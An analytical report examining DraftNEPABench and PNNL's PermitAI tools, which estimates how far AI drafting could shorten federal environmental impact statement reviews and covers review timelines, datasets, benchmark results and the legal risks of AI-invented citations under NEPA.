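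The benchmark's published sections average 1,266 words, so 33 hours per section is about 38 words an hour. This is plausible for someone who also has to read half a dozen technical documents. But saving 5 hours would still leave 28 hours of human work on a section that an agent drafts in about ten minutes. Either most of the time goes on work the agent doesn't do, or checking and correcting the draft takes almost as long as writing the section by hand. In either case, a faster agent would barely help, but one whose drafts needed less checking might help a lot.

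The experts found that a few of Codex CLI's drafts needed more work than writing the section without AI, but Acharya and colleagues don't report how many. Suppose a good draft saves 5 hours and a bad one adds 5. If one draft in four is bad, the average saving falls to 2.5 hours, or 7.5%, and if half are bad, it falls to zero. A writer could limit the loss by abandoning a bad draft early, but factual errors in a well-written section are hard to spot quickly.

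Bad drafts would probably be more common in an agency than in the study, because the experts saw only the draft that AI judges had rated best out of five. On the other hand, the experts noted that Claude Code's drafts sometimes needed fewer revisions than the other agents'. If the 15% is mainly an estimate for Codex CLI, it may be too low for a better agent.

Measuring a saving this small would take a lot of specialists' time, which may be why nobody has published a trial. Suppose the time needed for comparable sections has a standard deviation of 40% of the average. A trial would then need about 110 sections drafted with an agent and 110 without, according to a standard sample-size formula. At around 30 hours each, that is nearly 7,000 hours of work. Having each specialist draft some sections both ways would reduce the number, but the trial would still take much more work than grading 75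 drafts.

### How long an EIS takes

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, published the most complete recent figures in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). It measured how long 1,903 EISs took from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces that it will prepare an EIS, to the final document.

| Year of final EIS | Finished within two years | Median time (years) |
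|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24% | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 41% | 2.2 |

The median fell by 39% in five years, before any of the agents in the study existed, so other changes can evidently have a much larger effect than a 15% saving in drafting time. The council credits legal and regulatory reforms, along with spending on faster permitting, but it didn't test this explanation. It also published the report in the last week of the Biden administration, which had good reason to want to show improvement.

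Some estimates are higher. The American Council on Renewable Energy, an industry group, cites an average of 4.5 years for 2010 to 2018 in its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, while the Council on Environmental Quality's median for the same period is 3.2 years. Part of the difference comes from a few very slow reviews, which raise the average but barely affect the median. Fifteen of the 1,903 EISs took between 13 and 14 years. The 4.5-year average also includes the time, typically 2.8 months, between the final EIS and the record of decision, the document in which the agency announces its choice.

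Even these figures can miss work done at the start. In E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Alex Herrgott, a former head of the federal Permitting Council, describes a "starting block loophole", in which agencies had studies done before they issued the notice of intent. This delayed the start of the official clock and made reviews look shorter than they were. Herrgott says the current administration has ended the practice. If so, official durations could rise even though projects take no longer.

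### Drafting as a share of the schedule

A 15% saving in drafting time shortens the whole review by 15% only if drafting takes up the entire schedule. If drafting takes up a fraction f of it, the saving is 0.15 × f. The median EIS finished in 2024 took 26 months:

| Share of the schedule spent drafting | Saving on the whole review | Time saved out of 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | About 24 days |
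| 50% | 7.5% | About 2 months |
| 100% | 15% | About 4 months |

The shares are illustrative because the council's data don't separate writing from other work or waiting. The last row is impossible in practice, but it shows the largest effect a 15% saving could have by this calculation.

The calculation also assumes that every hour saved brings the finish date forward, which is often untrue. If agents saved 5 hours on each of an EIS's 40 subsections, they would save 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. But specialists work in parallel, so if ten of them share the subsections, each saves about half a week. And if the noise specialist finishes early while everyone is waiting for a fish survey, the EIS isn't ready any sooner. The agency still saves some money, which may justify using an agent even if permits don't come faster.

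### What holds reviews up

The Council on Environmental Quality doesn't try to identify the causes of delay. It also doesn't subtract pauses from review times, because agencies haven't consistently recorded them. A four-year review may include a year when nobody worked on it, perhaps because the applicant changed its plans or Congress didn't provide money. The University of Utah's *Written Responses to Questions for the Record* (2023), prepared for Congress, also lists late project funding, changes to the proposal and approvals from non-federal bodies among the causes of delay.

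Staffing is another. Forrest Fleischman of the University of Minnesota studied reviews by the Forest Service and concluded that the real problem was a shortage of staff, funding or both, according to *Forest Service*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The administration's lawyers seem to agree that these factors matter. In *NEPA Reform & Energy Dominance*, Wood (2026) summarises a session with the general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality and treats funding, staffing and project readiness as conditions for a fast review.

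Consultation between agencies can add more time than faster drafting could plausibly save. Salmon live in both rivers and the sea, so a project that affects them may need reviews by two agencies. Herrgott told E&E News that doing these reviews at the same time had saved one project eight months. This is one person's account of one project, but eight months is twice the four months in the last row of the table.

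Lawsuits add delay both before and after an agency finishes an EIS. Opponents file about 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, according to Carlton Fields' *Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews*, and a court order for more analysis can slow a project dramatically. ACORE says agencies often take longer over an EIS to make it "litigation-proof". AI could speed up some of this defensive work, but an agent's undetected error could also give opponents grounds to sue. One lost case could delay a project by more time than the agents had saved on many others.

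People who study permitting also disagree about how much environmental review delays construction. The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favours strong regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life. Bagley's review of the evidence found that federal permitting substantially hinders building. If the Center is right, other causes would often still delay a project even if its EIS were finished much faster.

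### What the tasks leave out

DraftNEPABench tasks begin after most of these delays have ended. By then, the agency has defined the project, specialists have finished their surveys, and someone has collected the documents. A real review starts with scoping, when the agency decides which issues and alternatives to study, usually after hearing from the public and other agencies. If the agency decides during scoping to study another route for a transmission line, specialists may have to wait for the next nesting season to survey it, and a drafting agent cannot shorten that wait.

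Missing and conflicting data are a second gap. If two traffic studies gave different counts for the same road, an agent could choose one and write a convincing paragraph, but a specialist would need to find out why they differ and might have to commission a third study. In the benchmark, the published section already reflects the original writers' choice, and the task instruction may point the agent towards it.

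Agencies also have discretion over which alternatives are reasonable, whether an effect is significant and how much mitigation to require. These decisions can take months of negotiation and end up as a few sentences in the EIS. An agent can write those sentences quickly once somebody has made the decision. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring criteria don't fully cover whether a section would hold up in court, so the estimates of the saving may not have included the hours needed for legal review.

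### The case for larger savings

AI could eventually save much more than 15% of drafting time. The study's agents date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer errors, leaving specialists less to correct. Feedback from specialists during drafting should also help, as OpenAI expects.

Fast redrafting could also help when the proposal changes, which is one of the listed causes of delay. An agent could find the affected passages in every section and propose new text the same day. DraftNEPABench doesn't test this, because no task starts from an existing draft.

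AI can help with other steps too. The benchmark suite from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory includes tests for sorting public comments, extracting data from documents and analysing consultation with tribes, and the laboratory claims large savings for some of its own tools. Suppose drafting, research and comment handling take up 40% of a 26-month schedule, and AI halves that time. The review would then be about five months shorter, which would be a major improvement, but it would still take about 21 months.

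Staff shortages could make small savings more valuable than the 0.15 × f formula suggests. Suppose a wildlife biologist can finish one section a week and new sections arrive at random, averaging 0.9 a week. In the simplest queueing model, a section takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 weeks from arrival to completion, nearly all of it waiting. If an agent cuts the biologist's time per section by 15%, the biologist can finish about 1.18 a week, and the average falls by almost two thirds, to 1 ÷ (1.18 − 0.9), or about 3.6 weeks. This applies only where sections are waiting for a busy specialist, and an agency that responded by cutting staff would lose the benefit. But if Fleischman is right about the Forest Service, such queues may be common there.

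Shorter reviews may offer the best chance of large time savings. EISs make up 1% of an estimated 50,000 NEPA decisions a year, according to Ruple, Pleune and Heiny's *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *The Work Before the Work* reports that writing the project description was the slowest step in preparing categorical exclusions at Idaho National Laboratory, which now uses an AI tool to draft these descriptions. Because writing was the slowest step and the text followed predictable patterns, faster drafting should lead fairly directly to faster approval. DraftNEPABench doesn't include categorical exclusions.

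### From months to weeks

OpenAI expects the average time to approval for federally reviewed infrastructure projects to fall "from months to weeks". It expects this to happen "over time" but gives no date or calculation. The starting point is also unclear, because OpenAI also says in the same announcement that reviews often take years. "Months" better describes environmental assessments, the middle level of review. At the Department of Transportation, assessments that began and ended between 2021 and 2023 took an average of 9.6 months, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. That average is probably too low, because it excludes any assessments still unfinished at the end of 2023.

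For an EIS, the forecast would require cutting the schedule by 89%, from 26 months to 12 weeks. Even if AI eliminated drafting time, the review would be that short only if drafting had taken up nearly nine tenths of it. After the final EIS is complete, the agency typically takes another 2.8 months, or about 12 weeks, to issue its decision.

Recent legislation has aimed to save years rather than weeks. The timeline of rule changes in the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) includes a two-year limit for EISs, which Congress set in 2023, and a fast track from July 2025. Under the fast track, a sponsor who pays 125% of the cost of the review gets an EIS within one year. The permitting act of December 2026 may have changed these limits, but they show how quickly Congress recently thought a well-funded review could be finished.

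Some approvals may already take only weeks, for reasons unrelated to drafting agents. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) says the Interior Department's emergency procedures can permit certain energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. It also counts 195 categorical exclusions that agencies have adopted since the administration began, each of which lets some projects skip the longer documents. The White House's top environmental adviser has reported faster progress on permitting than in Trump's first term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026) attributes this to a court ruling that struck down older permitting rules and a Supreme Court decision that narrowed what agencies have to study.

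OpenAI's forecast could therefore come true for some projects even if AI contributes little. Average approval times will be poor evidence of AI's effect, because agencies are adopting AI while the rules are changing. A better test would compare similar projects under the same procedures, some with drafting agents and some without, and record how long each spent on writing, checking and waiting for other people.

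## The PermitAI data and tools around the test

PermitAI's tools help federal staff search a large collection of past environmental reviews and write new documents. PNNL uses DraftNEPABench and the programme's other tests to check how well AI models do this work.

### Origins and funding

PermitAI began under President Biden. An executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Department of Energy to speed up environmental permitting with AI, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) received $300,000 for a prototype, according to the laboratory's *Faster, More Informed Environmental Permitting with AI-Guided Support* (2024). The prototype became the centrepiece of VoltAIc, a $13 million initiative to speed up permitting for clean energy. By December 2024, PNNL had another $10 million and hoped to have publicly searchable tools within two years. Two years later, anyone can download the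 data, but most of the tools are open only to federal staff.

The programme continued after the change of administration with a broader purpose. The Department of Energy's *Faster, Better Permitting with PermitAI* (2025) describes the programme's aim as faster permitting for American energy in general and doesn't mention clean energy.

By May 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) was looking for commercial partners or new funding to develop the technology further, according to its slides. Its catalogue offers several of the tools to companies that sign partnership agreements. PNNL both tests AI drafting and offers its own drafting tool, so it has an interest in agencies finding such tools useful.

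### The White House's push for shared data

On 15 April 2025, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Updating Permitting Technology for the 21st Century*, which orders agencies to make "maximum use of technology" in environmental reviews and permits. It also aims to end paper applications and stop agencies asking for the same data twice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Seeks to Boost Use of Technology to Speed Up Permitting* (2025).

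The Council on Environmental Quality followed in May with its *Permitting Technology Action Plan*, which gave a dozen agencies 90 days to adopt a common data standard and begin implementing it. The plan also lists ten functions that agencies' systems should have. Construction Dive gives automated project screening and automated analysis of public comments as examples.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA and Permitting Data and Technology Standard* (2025), which reached version 1.2 in August of that year, would have agencies describe projects, reviews and documents in the same way so that their systems could exchange data automatically. Without a shared standard, if a transmission line crosses land belonging to two agencies, one may file its review under the applicant's name and the other under a case number, and neither system can find the other's documents.

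PermitAI is older than the memorandum, but the memorandum helped it by pushing agencies to organise their records in the form its tools need. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promoted trials of PermitAI across agencies.

### The NEPA Text Corpus

The data behind the tools is the NEPA Text Corpus (NEPATEC), a free collection of environmental review documents in a form that software can search. These are its three versions:

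| Version | Released | Projects | Files | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2024 | 2,917 | About 26,000 | Environmental Protection Agency |
| 2.0 | August 2025 | 61,811 | 143,886 | Adds the Department of Energy, the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Land Management |
| 3.0 | August 2026 | 81,347 | 188,330 | Adds the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Department of Homeland Security |

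Many descriptions of PermitAI still give the size of version 2.0, either 120,000 or 140,000 documents. The larger number is a count of files, and a long EIS can fill several, which probably explains the difference. Version 3.0 arrived about eight months later than the Department of Energy had planned. It has 10.2 million pages and, for the first time, images, including about 637,000 maps.

EISs make up 15% of the projects and 74% of the pages in version 3.0, according to figures in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC3.0)*. An EIS project averages about 600 pages, compared with about six for a categorical exclusion. Only around 1% of NEPA decisions involve an EIS, so the corpus greatly overrepresents EISs. This doesn't matter to someone looking for earlier studies of a river, but it could mislead someone using the corpus to learn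 how agencies usually handle a type of project.

Each file has labels at the project, process, document and file levels, which follow the council's standard. For example, the project might be a geothermal plant, the process its NEPA review, the document the final EIS, and the file the second volume of that EIS. Other labels record the location, the lead agency, the sponsor and the type of project. A user can use the labels to find every final EIS on geothermal plants in Nevada, which a plain text search would do badly.

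Labelling so many files by hand would have cost too much, so *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Experts labelled about 300 documents, and the researchers kept rewriting the model's instructions until its labels matched the experts'. In a later talk, *Accelerating Environmental Permitting Through AI-Driven Data Enrichment*, Bhattacharjee showed that rewording the instructions raised the model's accuracy on project titles from 27% with a simple request to 91% with the eighth version.

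The model labelled 78 of 96 EIS volume and section titles correctly, which is 81%. Munikoti and colleagues give the figure as 90.7% and report that every type of label passed 90% accuracy, but Bhattacharjee's talk has the correct figure. The researchers also tuned the instructions on the same labelled documents they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make results look better than they would on new documents.

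In a second, more convincing check, ten evaluators compared the labels on 643 documents with the original PDFs and gave them an average of 4.48 out of 5. The lowest average, 3.76, was for the legal category of the Bureau of Land Management's exclusions, so a search that filters by this category is more likely to miss relevant cases.

### Court cases in PermitTEC

In April 2026, PNNL released a companion dataset called the Permitting Text Corpus (PermitTEC). The first version covers lawsuits, not permits. In *PermitTEC v0.1*, Bhattacharjee, Mohankumar and colleagues collected details of 761 federal court cases about NEPA and related laws, including the court, the parties, the date and who won.

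They also tried to connect each case to the project it concerned. This is hard because judges often use a project's informal name and may not say which document is in dispute. The team matched 223 cases to 168 projects in NEPATEC, and 165 of those projects had an EIS. The share may be different for NEPA lawsuits as a whole, because most of the 761 cases remain unmatched and some kinds are especially hard to match. One case, for example, challenged 260 drilling permits, each with its own environmental assessment.

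Bhattacharjee and colleagues hope that the data will help predict which projects face a high risk of lawsuits and show which ways of preparing documents hold up in court. The data could eventually help address a weakness of DraftNEPABench, whose rubrics don't fully cover legal strength. But a dataset of lawsuits leaves out reviews that nobody challenged, and researchers would need to add those before they could say what makes a document legally safer.

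### What the tools do

The table describes the main tools, based on the current account by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and its slides.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA, with the chatbot ChatNEPA | Keywords, filters, a place on a map or a question | Past documents, and answers that users can check against them |
| CommentNEPA | Letters from the public about a project | Separate comments sorted by topic, with duplicates identified and summaries |
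| EngageNEPA | Notices from the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and the Department of Energy's website | A searchable list of meetings and chances to comment, with summaries |
| WriteNEPA | Reports, websites, federal data and rules on style and format | A first draft of parts of an EIS or environmental assessment |
| PermitCE | A project's description and location | Categorical exclusions that might apply |
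| PermitReg | A document's citations of laws and regulations | Warnings about citations that may be incomplete, unsupported or out of date |

CommentNEPA has the most specific claims about performance. Staff normally take about five minutes to mark each comment in a letter and sort it by topic, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *CommentNEPA* (2025). That is 12 comments an hour, while the tool processes more than 2,500. PNNL's slides report an average time saving of 94%, based on more than ten sets of comments from four agencies. The saving covers sorting and summarising, and staff still have to answer the comments. The slides describe the tool's sorting as "generally" similar to the experts' but don't give a rate of agreement, so it isn't clear how many comments it missorts or misses.

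PermitReg addresses outdated regulatory information, a problem that also affected some of the published sections in the benchmark. But it checks only legal citations, so it wouldn't detect an incorrect site acreage that a draft attributes to a real report.

PNNL has also released NEPA-MCP, free software that connects AI agents to more than 20 sources of federal data on subjects such as wetlands, floodplains and protected species. It works with Claude Code and Codex, two of the agents in the DraftNEPABench study. In the benchmark, a specialist had already listed the source documents, but an agent with NEPA-MCP could look up some of the basic facts about a site on its own. PNNL intends the software for early screening and advises users to confirm important findings in the official records.

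### Did the benchmark shape WriteNEPA?

WriteNEPA is a recent tool. In July 2025, the Department of Energy said PermitAI would "eventually" help with drafting. In August, Route Fifty (2025) reported that PNNL was testing three tools with agencies but was still planning the drafting assistant. By May 2026, WriteNEPA had its own entry in the slides.

It builds an outline, fills the gaps with information from chosen sources, and checks the text against approved sources. The coding agents in the benchmark had more freedom to choose what to read.

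PNNL's slides misleadingly present DraftNEPABench as the evaluation of WriteNEPA. The study didn't test WriteNEPA, so the scores and the estimated 15% saving in drafting time don't apply to it. PNNL has both WriteNEPA and the 102 tasks, so it could run that test, but it doesn't appear to have published a result.

The benchmark may still have influenced WriteNEPA's design. Sarthak Chaturvedi, who co-wrote the study, also presented WriteNEPA at a 2026 conference, so at least one person knew both projects well. But PNNL hasn't described any change to WriteNEPA based on the benchmark's results.

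### Who uses the tools

SearchNEPA had about 30 testers in December 2024, all at the Department of Energy. PNNL puts the number of people with access at more than 700 in its May 2026 slides and more than 600 on its current website. They include staff from the Departments of Energy, Agriculture and the Interior, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Army Corps of Engineers. PNNL doesn't report how many use the tool regularly.

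PNNL is inconsistent about how finished the tools are. It describes SearchNEPA and CommentNEPA as in production and WriteNEPA as between production and testing in its list of services, but its page on the tools describes all of them as available only for testing by federal users.

There is no public evidence that an agency has used WriteNEPA on a live review, and PNNL hasn't named an EIS that contains text from the tool. The evidence is stronger for CommentNEPA, because its trials used real comments, but it's unclear from the slides whether agencies used the output in their decisions or compared it with work that staff had already done.

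### The claim that PermitAI halves review time

This claim seems to come from a webinar that PNNL and the Department of Energy held on 19 May 2026. The Department of Energy's *National Lab Discovery Series* (2026) hosts the recording, but its description doesn't include the claim. The slides contain two similar figures. One is "around 50% efficiency gains in NEPA research", in a summary of feedback from people testing SearchNEPA. The other is for PermitAI as a whole, a gain of "up to 50%" for federal NEPA experts.

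The first figure is about research, the time staff spend finding and reading earlier documents. If research takes up a fifth of a specialist's hours, halving it would save 10% of their total hours, and the effect on the finish date could be smaller still. The saving on research is also uncertain, because "efficiency" can mean less time per task or more work per hour. Doing 50% more work per hour cuts the time for each task by a third, not half.

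PNNL also doesn't explain in the slides how it arrived at the number. It may have timed people with and without SearchNEPA or asked testers for an estimate, and it doesn't say how many people took part or what tasks they did. Bhattacharjee's talk repeats the "up to 50%" figure without giving a method. None of this is evidence that anyone has finished a review in half the time, though it is reasonable to believe that a good search tool saves a lot of time for people who used to search separate agency websites.

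### NEPABench and the first question-answering test

DraftNEPABench belongs to NEPABench, a suite that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory divides into seven parts. One part tests question answering and another tests drafting. Two test whether a model can extract labels like those in NEPATEC, one from EISs and one from environmental assessments. The other three cover consultation with tribes, Federal Register notices and public comments. The 102 drafting tasks are about 1% of the suite's more than 10,000 test items, so drafting performance would barely affect an average across all the items.

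The question-answering part, NEPAQuAD, came first. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made. Experts chose ten passages from each of nine EISs, and GPT-4 wrote 28 questions about each passage, with answers and supporting quotations. The researchers removed badly formatted and poor questions, which reduced the set from 2,520 to 1,590. About half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest asked for things like comparisons, steps in a process or likely effects.

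The study tested five models using MAPLE, software that PNNL wrote to run different companies' models on the same questions. Each model answered under four conditions: with no document, with the text of the whole EIS, with three passages found by a search, and with the exact passage behind the question. Yes-or-no answers were marked right or wrong. For other answers, three quarters of the score came from GPT-4's judgement of the answer's factual accuracy and one quarter from its similarity in meaning to the expected answer.

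| Model | No document | Whole EIS | Search results | Exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 66.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8% | 65.9% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 61.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 72.7% |

Surprisingly, three of the five models did worse with the whole EIS than with no document. Part of the reason may be that some documents were too long for some models. The longest had more than 600,000 tokens, and the researchers had to cut the text to 128,000 for GPT-4 and Claude, which could have removed the answer. But Gemini could read far more and still gained only three points from the full text. Search results raised every model's score by at least seven points over having no document.

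Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the scores with no document are less impressive than they look. The top scores may be slightly too low. Experts checked 100 of the questions and judged seven of GPT-4's answers wrong, so a model could lose marks for a correct reply. Each model answered only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

These models are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The study helps explain the design of DraftNEPABench, whose baseline used the same basic method, retrieval. Retrieval suited NEPAQuAD better, because the answer to each question was in a single passage, while an EIS section draws on several documents.

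## What the law asks of an AI-assisted statement

A court could still rule against an EIS whose every section scored 5 on DraftNEPABench. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully capture legal defensibility, or how well a document would stand up to a lawsuit. The rubrics compare a draft with the published section, which a judge may never have examined.

Courts also look at much that is outside the text. Suppose a draft states that the agency consulted a tribe about burial sites along the route of a transmission line. A grader can confirm that the published section contains the same statement, but a judge would want to see the letters and meeting notes. A test of legal strength would need the agency's whole file, including public comments and the agency's replies. Graders would also have to read the draft as an opposing lawyer would, looking for contradictions between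 sections as well as faults within them.

Researchers could start with PNNL's dataset of court cases. They could take EISs that judges found inadequate, give an agent the same source documents, and have lawyers check whether its draft repeats the fault. They would have to choose the cases carefully, because courts might now uphold some EISs that they rejected before 2025.

### Duties, page limits and deadlines

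Congress added several duties to NEPA in 2023, many of which had previously existed only in regulations. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) lists the main ones for an EIS. Agencies must consider reasonably foreseeable effects, use reliable data, and ensure the professional integrity of the analysis, including its scientific integrity. These duties are the same whether a person or an AI system writes the draft. If an AI agent invents a fish count and attributes it to a sound survey, the agency breaches both the data and the integrity requirements.

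The 2023 changes also generally limit an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for the most complex projects, and generally give the agency two years to finish it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limit. The agency can extend the deadline, but only by as much time as necessary, and a project's sponsor can go to court if the agency misses it.

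At 500 words a page, the 150-page limit allows 75,000 words, enough for about 59 sections of the benchmark's average length. If an agent's drafts ran 20% too long, the document would be 30 pages over. The experts complained that Claude Code was wordy, which matters under a page limit because someone has to cut the extra text without removing a fact that the conclusions depend on.

The deadline pushes agencies towards AI. Saren argues that similar limits from the first Trump administration encouraged faster drafting but also tempted agencies to adopt AI tools without enough transparency or supervision.

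### How a court reviews an EIS

NEPA has no general provision for lawsuits, so opponents usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers most decisions by federal agencies. That act lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A decision can fail this test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence.

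The court checks whether the agency's reasoning is supported by the administrative record, the file of material the agency had when it decided. It doesn't redo the science. Citations are therefore unusually important. If an EIS cites a groundwater study for the claim that a mine won't affect nearby wells, and the study isn't in the record or reached a different conclusion, the agency may have no support for the claim. It generally can't offer a new justification once the lawsuit has begun.

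Better drafting would prevent only some lawsuits, because opponents also sue when an agency has prepared no NEPA document. Common complaints about the documents themselves include misjudging how significant an effect is and ignoring relevant information or comments. But Saren cites research showing that more than half of NEPA suits against the Forest Service alleged that it had wrongly skipped an EIS or an environmental assessment.

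When an agency loses in court, the ordinary remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act is vacatur, which cancels the approval, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court may instead leave the approval in force while the agency redoes part of its analysis. Judges can also order work to stop, though they do this less often.

### What Seven County changed

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* made EISs much harder to challenge. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, bound for refineries on the Gulf Coast. A lower court had cancelled the railway's approval, partly because the EIS didn't fully examine the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining on the coast.

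The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells, and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about which effects to study and in how much detail. It also said that a flaw in an EIS doesn't automatically justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better analysis. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but only five joined the main opinion. In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) criticises that opinion for treating NEPA as a procedural burden and argues that weaker reviews shift the costs of development onto the public rather than reducing them.

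Agencies have done well in court since then. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reported in March that lower courts had mostly upheld environmental reviews and that only three had cancelled an agency's action. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) found that agencies won 12 of 13 rulings issued after the decision. That is a small sample, and agencies were already winning most NEPA cases, so the decision doesn't account for all of their success.

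Many of the mistakes that lower a draft's score on DraftNEPABench would probably not lead a court to overturn a statement under this kind of review. If a draft gives the wrong acreage for a technical area at Los Alamos, or describes the local vegetation in less detail than the published section, a judge is unlikely to conclude that the error could have changed the agency's decision. An agency could reasonably see *Seven County* as lowering the legal risk of using AI.

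But courts defer only to choices that an agency made and explained. Suppose an EIS concludes, based on two papers that an AI system made up, that a dam would have only minor effects on salmon. The agency can't ask the court to respect its expert reading of papers that don't exist. The error also meets the Supreme Court's test for a serious flaw, because the agency might have decided differently with accurate information about the salmon. A misread source could do the same damage, and reviewers are more likely to miss it because the document exists and the citation looks correct.

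Another, more basic argument against relying on deference is that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", as the Supreme Court wrote in 1989. An official who approves an AI-written analysis without reading it is uninformed in a fairly literal sense. Opponents would find it hard to prove that the official hadn't read it, because courts generally presume that officials did their jobs and rarely let opponents question them about it. Opponents would have to rely on errors visible in the document.

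The stronger of Saren's two warnings is that AI-assisted work will be vulnerable if nobody can trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. Even after *Seven County*, an agency has to explain its reasoning. Saren also expects AI-written EISs to face closer scrutiny because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges often accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law. That seems too pessimistic for most of an EIS. The 2024 decision was about what laws mean, while an EIS mostly contains facts and predictions, on which judges are supposed to defer to the agency under *Seven County*. Zeeh (2026) also notes that NEPA generally wasn't subject to Chevron deference even before the 2024 decision.

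The standard could change again, because the Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear another NEPA case. The case could profoundly affect permitting, according to the National Law Review.

### A court case about invented citations

No court appears to have invalidated an EIS or any other NEPA document over AI errors yet. The closest federal case is only an analogy because it concerns teenage pregnancy, but the judge applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts also use to review NEPA documents.

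In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring programmes funded by its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices had seven footnotes meant to support the idea. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the plaintiffs checked them and found that two of the cited articles didn't exist. Three more footnotes named real authors but journals that had never published the work. Those authors had written similar articles elsewhere, but these didn't support HHS's claims. One of them was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, although HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions.

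Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" in his 19 August 2026 opinion in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. He was drawing an inference from the pattern of errors and did not find that HHS had used AI. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), goes further than he did.

The citations mattered because the law requires three quarters of the programme's money to go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and HHS had little evidence that body literacy did. Judge Cooper wrote that the department could choose its own policy on teenage pregnancy but couldn't impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. An EIS usually has far more sources, and *Seven County* gives agencies more room for error, so a few bad references in a background section might not matter. The risk is greatest where a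 legally important conclusion depends on one or two sources.

An opponent can also find this kind of error easily. One lawyer can quickly check seven footnotes, and the judge in this case issued the opinion about five weeks after the plaintiffs sued. Southern Fried Science, a blog about marine science and conservation, already urges environmental groups to check agencies' references and go to court over invented ones. Former federal officials have given a similar warning about using AI to write regulations, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

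NEPA reviews contain comparable mistakes that nobody has linked to AI. Inside Climate News' *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* describes one in the Bureau of Land Management's environmental assessment for an oil and gas lease sale. The bureau rated every parcel as a high preference for leasing, but supported this with a table of different parcels from the previous quarter's sale. Some environmental groups wondered whether it had analysed the new parcels at all.

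Reusing an old environmental review may violate NEPA even when its text is accurate. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that the Bureau of Land Management used a review of a solar power plant to approve the first data centre on federal land. An Interior Department appeals board put the approval on hold because opponents were likely to show that this violated NEPA. An agent that searches past reviews for useful passages could make the same mistake much faster, unless someone checks whether the old analysis fits the new project.

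### The rules in December 2026

For decades, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations governed how all agencies carried out NEPA. The council withdrew them in April 2025 and gave agencies 12 months to write or revise their own procedures. Several agencies, including the Departments of the Interior and Agriculture, published new procedures that July. A drafting tool now has to follow the lead agency's procedures.

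The changes also affect who sees a draft. Under the council's rules, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft EIS. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in December 2025, accuses the Interior Department of eliminating the public's role in its reviews. The plaintiffs object that the department no longer requires public involvement in environmental assessments or draft EISs (Schwabe, *NGOs Challenge Trump Administration’s Streamlined Approach to NEPA Implementation*). Environmental groups filed a similar suit over national forests in January 2026, according to DiGiacomo-Rapp's *Suit claims Trump admin snubbed NEPA public input regs* (2026).

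Public comment is one of the few ways people who know the area check a draft. A resident may notice that the draft lists a well in the wrong county, which a reviewer in Washington would miss. If agencies drop public comment while using more AI, they lose a free source of corrections when they need it more.

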